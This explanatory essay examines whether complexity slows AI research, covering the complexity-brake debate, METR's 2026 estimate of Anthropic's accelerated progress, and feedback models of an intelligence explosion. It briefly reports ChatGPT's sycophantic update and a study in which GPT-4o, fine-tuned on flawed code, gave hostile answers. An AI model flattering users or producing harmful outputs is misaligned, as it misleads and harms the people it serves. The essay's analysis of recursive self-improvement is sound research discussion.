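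The model fits the work of AI researchers better. They choose the training data, the architecture, the size of each training step and the rewards for good answers, among other things, and they usually find out by experiment whether a change helps. Many of these choices depend on each other. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". Adding or removing one input in a trained system may change the best weights for all the other inputs. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues also warned that when each model in a chain corrects the errors of the one before, improving one model can make the whole system worse, because the later models have learned to correct errors that it no longer makes.

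They were writing about systems for jobs such as ranking advertisements, before large language models existed, but later cases show the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the flattery. Earlier that year, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code.

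The ChatGPT case also differs from the cost model, in which inventors always know the total cost of a change before they accept it. OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. When developers can't see every effect of a change, links between parts can lead them to accept bad changes as well as reject good ones.

"Changing anything changes everything" is still an exaggeration, and researchers can sometimes stop one part from depending on another. The best size of training step normally depends on how wide a network's layers are, so developers who widened a network had to find a new step size. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to rescale a network so that the best step size stays almost the same at every width. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published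 version of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the large model once. This is close to what Simon recommended, since developers can now change the width without choosing the step size again. Yang and his colleagues needed mathematical theory to find the rescaling, much as Hewlett-Packard needed the physics of bubbles.

Applying the cost model properly would require measuring the links between choices in a training recipe. Two choices are linked if changing both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A recipe with 20 choices has 190 pairs to test, which is practical on small models, though the results might not hold for large ones. The results would also depend on what counts as one choice. McNerney and colleagues note that engineers who list whole systems, such as a car's electrical system, will generally get a different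 design complexity from engineers who list every part. Training data could similarly count as one component or thousands.

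## Does AI research slow down as its systems grow more complicated?

Allen and Greaves proposed the complexity brake in October 2011, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that machine intelligence would far surpass human intelligence by 2045 and transform society, an event he called the singularity. He relied heavily on the exponential growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, answered that faster computers would not be enough. Their argument runs like this:

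1. Human-level AI needs much better software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. Each advance in that understanding reveals more to explain, and scientists need more specialised knowledge and more intricate theories to explain it.
4. Progress towards the software will therefore be too slow to produce a singularity by 2045.

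They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

### Kurzweil's reply and the premise about understanding

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. His main argument was that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain. Many ordinary programs are larger. He argued that the brain looks so intricate because it repeats a modest number of designs many times and then learns from experience.

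The size of a set of instructions is a poor guide to how hard the result is to understand, though. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit in 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, yet they produce patterns that nobody foresaw. Kurzweil's estimate puts an upper limit on how much a designer would have to specify, but someone who had all 25 million bytes might still be unable to work out what they do.

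Kurzweil defended his forecasts more convincingly. Allen and Greaves had objected that his "law of accelerating returns" was not a physical law. He answered that a gas behaves predictably even though nobody can predict the path of any one molecule, and that technology as a whole might similarly follow a smooth curve. Scaling laws have since provided a good example of such a curve, although it could still flatten.

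The brake's second premise turned out to be its weakest part. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes to the software from Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the last two would also require a great deal of understanding. Within days, Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can build and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon expected them to do it by scanning brains. Brain scanning has not produced human-level AI, but the objection was right about training, which gave networks command of language, programming and mathematics without a complete theory of how people do these things.

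Allen and Greaves wrote that children acquire general knowledge of the world first and specialised knowledge later, whereas AI researchers built narrow systems and hoped to combine them into a general one. Language model developers have since reversed the researchers' order. They first train a network on text about almost everything, then train it further on particular skills.

The third premise has held up better. Neuroscientists still have no complete theory of cognition, and Anthropic's interpretability team found it difficult to fully explain how its models work, even though it could read every weight. Understanding may well get harder as scientists learn more. But developers have found a way to improve AI without waiting for that understanding, so AI's capabilities need not improve more slowly as a result.

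### "Lossy self-improvement"

A modern version of the brake has to explain why *building* AI gets harder. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offered an explanation in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing their successors, but argues that friction will use up much of the benefit, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

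The passage that Lambert quotes as Allen's argument includes two claims that are not in the 2011 article. One is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The other is the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's thesis that societies get diminishing returns from becoming more complex, and may eventually collapse. These claims are about inventors in general and whole civilisations, whereas Allen and Greaves were writing about the science of cognition. Their argument doesn't need the patent figures and gains little from them, because patent counts also depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent.

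Lambert's own case rests on three kinds of friction. The first is that automated research works best on a narrow target. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had recently released a program that lets AI agents run experiments to reduce a model's error on a test set. But a leading model has to do well on many measures, and users don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

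The argument for a slowdown depends on interactions between a system's parts, because improving one ability can harm others. If each change that improves one ability has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 20 others, only about 12% of such changes would harm none of them (0.9²⁰). Agents could reject the harmful changes if they had a good test for every ability. They would still miss damage to anything nobody measured, as OpenAI did when its update made ChatGPT flatter people.

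Lambert's second point is that extra agents repeat one another's work, because similar models tend to produce similar ideas. If 100 agents each choose at random from the same 100 equally promising ideas, they will try about 63 different ones. A thousand agents will try practically all 100. Lambert adds that one researcher can direct three or four agents productively, but that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day.

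How serious this problem is depends on the task. A long proof divides into many lemmas, so a team of agents can share the work, as Anthropic's agents did on Fermat's Last Theorem, though they had a known proof to follow. The search for a new way to train models has no similar list of subtasks, and Lambert expects the intuition of the best few researchers to keep limiting progress there.

Finally, people decide which projects get computing power. Companies spend billions of dollars on it, so their leaders are unlikely to let AI agents allocate the whole budget. Lambert considers this a small source of friction but expects it to be permanent. This friction has little to do with complexity, since managers would ration an expensive resource even if the systems were simple.

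Lambert expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step" and thought that models might soon be able to replace most remote workers, which is one informal definition of AGI. But he compared the current improvement to the start of an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it begins to flatten. He also remembered the excitement over AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a network's design, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job. The precedent is weak, because AutoML programs could only search among options that people had listed, whereas the agents of 2026 could read papers and write new code.

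### Amdahl's law

To explain why more agents bring diminishing returns, Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to estimate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by the factor

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 writing code and analysing results and 10 waiting for a training run. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, making it about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so speeding up 90% of the work can make the project at most ten times faster.

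The law assumes that the share p stays fixed and that people keep doing the same work. If AI could also shorten the training run to one day, the maximum gain would rise from 10 to 100. Researchers can also reorganise their work around the tasks that have become faster, for example by using the time they save on coding to choose runs more carefully.

The same pattern shows up in ordinary software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both AI assistants and AI agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Faster coding had slowed down review, an effect that Amdahl's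 law doesn't account for.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have better evidence than patent counts that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in each. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that by 2014 this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

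Yet for most of that time the doublings came at a fairly steady pace. The two facts are compatible because

$$\text{rate of progress}=\text{progress per researcher}\times\text{number of researchers}$$

If output per researcher falls to an eighteenth and the number of researchers rises eighteenfold, the rate of progress doesn't change. About 21 doublings fit into the period, so each needed slightly over 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its early workforce, and progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the last doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two.

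A steady trend in AI therefore doesn't rule out that complexity is slowing research. The industry may be offsetting any slowdown by paying for more and more research, much as growth in the number of attempts hides the slowdown in the cost model of McNerney and colleagues. AI companies have had fast-growing revenue that they can spend on more computing power. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

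Ideas may also get harder to find for reasons other than complexity. Researchers may have used up the easy ones, or new researchers may need longer to learn what is already known. Evidence for the complexity brake would have to show that ideas get harder to find because the systems have become more intricate. Bloom and colleagues measured the decline but did not establish that complexity caused it.

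If AI can do research, companies can expand their research effort faster. They used to do this mainly by hiring people, which takes time, but they can run more copies of an AI model as soon as they have the computing power. How far this offsets any slowdown from growing complexity depends on how much AI is actually helping with research.

### Early attempts to measure the help

The simplest figures count lines of code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents came into use. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the number of lines doesn't measure their quality.

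Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what eight times as much code would mean for research. He argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions, and Anthropic's own warning gives reason to doubt the one about quality.

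Staff surveys are not much more informative. METR reviewed a survey of Anthropic's employees in May 2026 and found that it provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

An experiment that gives AI tools to some people and withholds them from others should be more reliable. METR ran one on experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025 and found that AI made them 20% slower. A second experiment began that August with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. More and more programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably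 gained most from it, so their absence made the benefit look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure how long each task took when a programmer ran several agents at once.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure how fast individuals complete tasks, but the complexity brake is a claim about how fast models improve. In late 2026, METR tried to measure the rate of improvement directly.

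### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to internal data at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Anthropic's models.

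Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR measured how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It obtained these figures:

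| Analysis | Rate after October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval makes this look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, produce the wider range.

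The assumption about difficulty matters because a capability score has no natural unit. If a score starts rising twice as fast, progress may have sped up, or each additional point may require a smaller improvement than before. Benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how much improvement each point requires. They are also becoming less useful for measuring the best models, which now get nearly everything right on many of them.

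METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, but stressed that this was a subjective judgement. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Brinsa reports that one researcher, who used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, now tried far more ideas. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

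Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would want to see to judge whether anything is slowing the research. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but outsiders have to take METR's word for this.

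Public data suggest a plausible explanation other than AI agents for the faster improvement of Anthropic's models in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method a year later.

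Epoch AI had found earlier in 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not. This supports the view that one new method alone can change the trend, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. It doesn't explain what METR saw in the unpublished evidence, and METR thought the causes had changed between late 2025 and October 2026. People without access to that evidence can be more confident that progress accelerated than about why it did.

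### How much extra work for twice the progress?

Even if METR is right on both counts, a doubled pace doesn't mean that research has stayed equally easy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows this with a three-step calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI capabilities improve through more training compute and through better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so progress in methods has to triple. If methods already contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it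 is due to AI.

Next, finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

$$\text{progress in methods}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computing power for experiments}}$$

If the supply of computing power follows its past trend, doubling progress in methods takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

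The last step accounts for the problem that Bloom and colleagues described. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months this takes about ten times the original labour in total.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra notes that this fits her model well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Amdahl's law can also reconcile the polls with a twofold overall speedup, without Cotra's model. If AI makes people 12 times faster at tasks that used to take 55% of their time, and no faster at the rest, their work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

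If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers are getting about ten times as much done but making about twice the progress. That is a large drag on progress, though progress accelerated despite it. Most of the drag comes from the fixed supply of computing power in the first two steps. The growing difficulty of ideas adds the least, raising the upper estimate only from nine to ten, and even that increase may have nothing to do with complexity.

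The AI forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) argues more narrowly in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent almost any gain. A shortage could still begin to matter later. Davidson also suggests that part of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, because reinforcement learning had opened up a new set of improvements. Difficulty therefore need not rise steadily. A new method can bring new ideas that are easy to find, and progress may become easier for a few years before it gets harder again.

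METR's result is weaker evidence against Lambert than against Allen and Greaves, because Lambert expects automated research to succeed at well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. He predicted that it would struggle to balance many goals at once and to find entirely new approaches. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Lambert's forecast would look doubtful if AI began to make such contributions regularly and the resulting models also improved at the same pace on work that nobody can grade automatically.

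## Would complexity stop an intelligence explosion?

If AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI, progress could speed up faster than growing difficulty slows it down. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

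This conclusion also assumes that successors don't become much harder to design. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, but each design takes twice as long as the one before. If the first design takes a year, the tenth successor arrives after 1,023 years and is only 2.6 times as capable as the original machine.

### The complexity barrier

Many AI researchers thought that self-improvement would stop at a low level. Hall (2007) explains in *Self-improving AI* that they called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every learning program they built had eventually stopped improving. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that searched for interesting new concepts, came closest to succeeding, but they stalled too.

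The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier looked for machines that could get past what he called the "complexity barrier". Factories normally make things simpler than themselves, so it isn't obvious how a machine could build something more complex than itself. Living cells show that the barrier can be passed, since they copy themselves and some of their descendants became far more complex. Hall argues that if search always stalled as Eurisko did, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life.

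People might still be unable to build an AI as intelligent as they are. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Even a mind that could build its equal might be unable to build anything smarter. Hall's best answer is the scientific community. A single scientist can get stuck in mistaken assumptions, but others eventually overturn them, and science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. If engineers can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them.

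Science has kept advancing, which is a good argument against a fixed ceiling but a poor one against a slowdown. Keeping up the pace can take more and more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found with computer chips. Hall himself expected a slower takeoff than others had imagined, because it would need many AIs at the level of research scientists.

He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. The prediction was wrong. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with 80% of the code the company merged.

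### Faster hardware instead of better software

Loosemore and Goertzel defended Good's conclusion in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They defined an explosion as any rise in intelligence from human level to about 100 or 1,000 times that level, measured roughly by the rate of new discoveries. They then addressed the futurist Anders Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks, which included software complexity. They argued that even if an AGI found its own software too complex to improve, it could develop faster hardware instead. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

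Loosemore had long argued that the crucial mechanisms of a mind may defy explanation, and the hardware argument is consistent with that view. Nobody has to understand a complex system to run it faster. A pattern in Conway's Game of Life goes through the same steps on a slow computer or a fast one. Speeding up every part of an AGI equally therefore preserves any mechanisms that nobody can explain, although the outside world will seem slower to the AGI.

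However, Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that an explosion absolutely requires an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. They thought any AGI would meet this requirement by definition, because it would have every ability that people have, and at least some people would understand its design. This is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's earlier view that nobody can derive a mind's behaviour from its mechanisms. If that view is right, an AGI can't do so either, however well it knows its own parts.

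Loosemore could reply that "understand" means something weaker here. The AGI might know how people found its design by experiment, and continue the experiments itself. But then its progress would depend on how quickly it could build and test new versions. Loosemore and Goertzel doubted that experiments would be a bottleneck. They observed that companies complained about a shortage of good researchers, not about slow physical processes, and thought it would be a strange coincidence if both limits applied at once. Both limits now seem to matter in AI research, since Cotra's calculation for Anthropic depends on a limited supply of computing power for experiments.

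The hardware argument is also somewhat weaker now. Loosemore and Goertzel imagined a brain-like AGI whose parts exchanged signals about once a millisecond, as neurons do, so that moving to ordinary electronics could make it 1,000 times faster. Today's AI systems already run on fast chips, so any further speedup has to come from better chips or more efficient software. Hall also suggested that a very fast AI of average human intelligence might get a lot of work done without making itself any smarter.

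Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that an explosion would be "a complex-system interaction", in which a tiny, unexpected factor might determine its speed. But they concluded that the step from a self-understanding AGI to an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt". That confidence is less consistent with Loosemore's other work than their acknowledgement of complexity.

### Peter Bishop's response

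The futurist Peter Bishop challenged the prerequisite in a response printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter in 2012. He argued that people don't understand how their own minds work and might build an AGI without finding out. The AGI would not have to understand itself either, especially if it were a neural network, which, unlike ordinary software, has no program to read.

Bishop thought it "literally impossible" to understand why neural networks make the judgements they do. That goes too far, since Lindsey and colleagues have traced some of Claude's reasoning, but he was largely right. If people can build a capable AI by training and testing, without fully understanding how it works, an AI can use the same methods to build its successor, which makes an intelligence explosion easier to start.

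He was more sceptical about speed, though he left the question open ("Explosive development? Who knows?"). He reckoned that the only known case of one intelligence creating another would have taken people some 50,000 years. That is weak evidence about how long a machine would take, because people had no computers for nearly all of that time.

### Naam's arithmetic

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam quantified the argument from difficulty. Simulating a molecule gets much harder as its size increases, with the difficulty growing faster than the size, and he suspected that designing minds is similar. If the difficulty rises as the square of the intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, quotes and answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

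Naam's figure of 70% seems to come from a square root. Suppose the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, so the AI can overcome twice the difficulty. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, the AI can design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of its own. But by the same rule, the team could design only a mind with an intelligence of 1, and Naam's example starts with a team that has already produced an AI with an intelligence of 2.

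A spreadsheet made by one of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, avoids this inconsistency. It assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can design a mind of intelligence 2. Under the square rule, designing a mind of intelligence 2 is 2² = 4 units of difficulty, so a mind of intelligence I can manage 4 × I units, and its successor has an intelligence of

$$I_{\text{next}}=\sqrt{4I}=2\sqrt{I}$$

The series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. Each AI is smarter than its maker, but the gains shrink. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence prevents a runaway. This is correct for the spreadsheet, but the limit depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises:

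| Difficulty rises as intelligence to the power | Limit, compared with the original team |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.8 times |

A process that stops at 2,048 times a research team's ability would still count as an intelligence explosion as Good, or Loosemore and Goertzel, use the term.

Discussing Naam's phrase "escape velocity", Branwen points out that Good never said intelligence had to grow forever. An AI that stopped improving somewhere above human level could still transform the world. Small advantages can also have large effects in a contest. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied an expected score of about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

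Branwen also points out that an AI could copy itself, so its successor need never be less intelligent than it is. The strongest reply is that the spreadsheet holds computing power fixed. If the AI's makers double the computing power with every generation, and ability to do research is proportional to intelligence times computing power, the square rule gives intelligence levels of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The difficulty still rises, but the added computing power makes up for it. Companies can't double their spending indefinitely, so this shows only that Naam's conclusion depends on the budget.

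Designing minds also may not be as hard as Naam's examples suggest. Finding the exact shortest route through many cities is extremely hard, but Branwen notes that people have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Similarly, an AI researcher only needs to improve on existing designs, not find the best possible one.

### When feedback outruns difficulty

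The cost model of McNerney and colleagues, in which links between parts slow improvement, can make the condition for a runaway more precise. They did not apply it to AI that improves itself, so this extension is an illustration and not one of their results. In their model, each attempt lowers the cost c by K × c^(γd + 1) on average, where K is a constant, d counts the linked components and γ measures how hard each is to improve. Let capability be A = 1/c, so that capability doubles when the cost halves. Then, with t as the number of attempts,

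$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\frac{1}{c^2}\frac{dc}{dt}=K\,A^{\,1-\gamma d}$$

Now suppose that AI makes the attempts, and that a more capable AI makes more of them. If the number of attempts per year is R × A^λ, where R is a constant and λ measures the strength of the feedback, then in calendar time τ

$$\frac{dA}{d\tau}=K R\,A^{\,1+\lambda-\gamma d}$$

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − γd). There are three cases:

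- If λ is greater than γd, the growth rate rises as capability rises, and growth runs away.
- If they are equal, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- If λ is less than γd, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose λ = 1, so that doubling capability doubles the number of attempts, and γd = 3, which matches the typical fall in factory costs. Capability then grows roughly as the square root of time. If the first doubling takes one year, the next three take 4, 16 and 64 years. Each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, compared with eight times without feedback, so the AI's help is valuable but far too weak to cause an explosion.

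People can also add computing power and staff. Suppose this outside support triples the number of attempts every year, on top of what the AI adds. With γd = 3, capability would eventually grow 1.44-fold a year without feedback and 1.73-fold with λ = 1. The feedback raises the exponential growth rate by half, so AI can permanently accelerate its own development without causing runaway growth.

Both λ and γd can change. Lambert expects agents to repeat one another's work, which would lower λ. An AI that chose its experiments better than at random would get more from each attempt, and one that found ways to separate linked parts would lower γd.

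*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, derives an equation of the same form from an economic theory of innovation, with γd replaced by β, a measure of how much harder ideas get to find. The paper's main criticism of such equations is that they treat feedback as continuous, although a new model or chip takes time to build. It calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time.

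Suppose faster chips speed up the AI researchers who design the next chips. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, the speed stays finite, but the chips would still be about 65,000 times faster after ten years. The paper concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than earlier models implied, but that even a constant tenfold speed-up of research could be dangerous.

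### How strong is the loop now?

Nine economists tried to estimate the strength of the feedback from real data. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the nine, introduced their paper in a METR note in July. In a version from September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

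$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The terms are:

- **g_A / g_R**, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. The economists assume that both have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
- **ε_{C,A}**, the effect of efficiency on capability. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a value of 6.5.
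- **ε_{R,C}**, the effect of capability on research effort. The economists have almost no direct evidence for this one.

They therefore calculate how large the unknown term would have to be. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

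Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the loop about 0.56 times as strong as it needs to be.

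This is the same test as comparing λ with γd. In the cost model, the ratio of the growth rates equals 1/γd, so the economists' figures correspond to γd = 1 and λ = 0.56. The links between parts would then be a much smaller obstacle than in the factory example. If outside inputs kept growing at their old rate, feedback of this strength would eventually make efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

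The result depends heavily on the inputs. The economists mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an estimate that efficiency across the whole of AI development grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these into their formula gives the following strengths, where 1 is the threshold:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
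|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The bottom right figure is above the threshold, but it combines the fastest estimate of progress with a productivity gain that the economists consider very likely too high. Engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, which needs computing power as well as labour. But the calculation leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more computing power. The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

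Naam (2026) is more pessimistic. In September 2026, he wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which all nine economists belong, so he probably disagrees with them more about the data than the mathematics. His estimate is equivalent to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on their scale. With efficiency tripling each year, that would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points.

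This argument is much better than Naam's earlier one, because it rests on measurements and doesn't assume a fixed budget. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) extends it to large teams of agents and doubts that running many in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of training more than others. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total computing power needed falls by only about half. AI might also become much better at tasks with checkable results, including parts of its own development, without improving as quickly at other work.

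Passing the threshold might not be obvious either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. In its model, improvements can begin to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without compounding. Whitfill and Cunningham call their own calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

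### What forecasters expect

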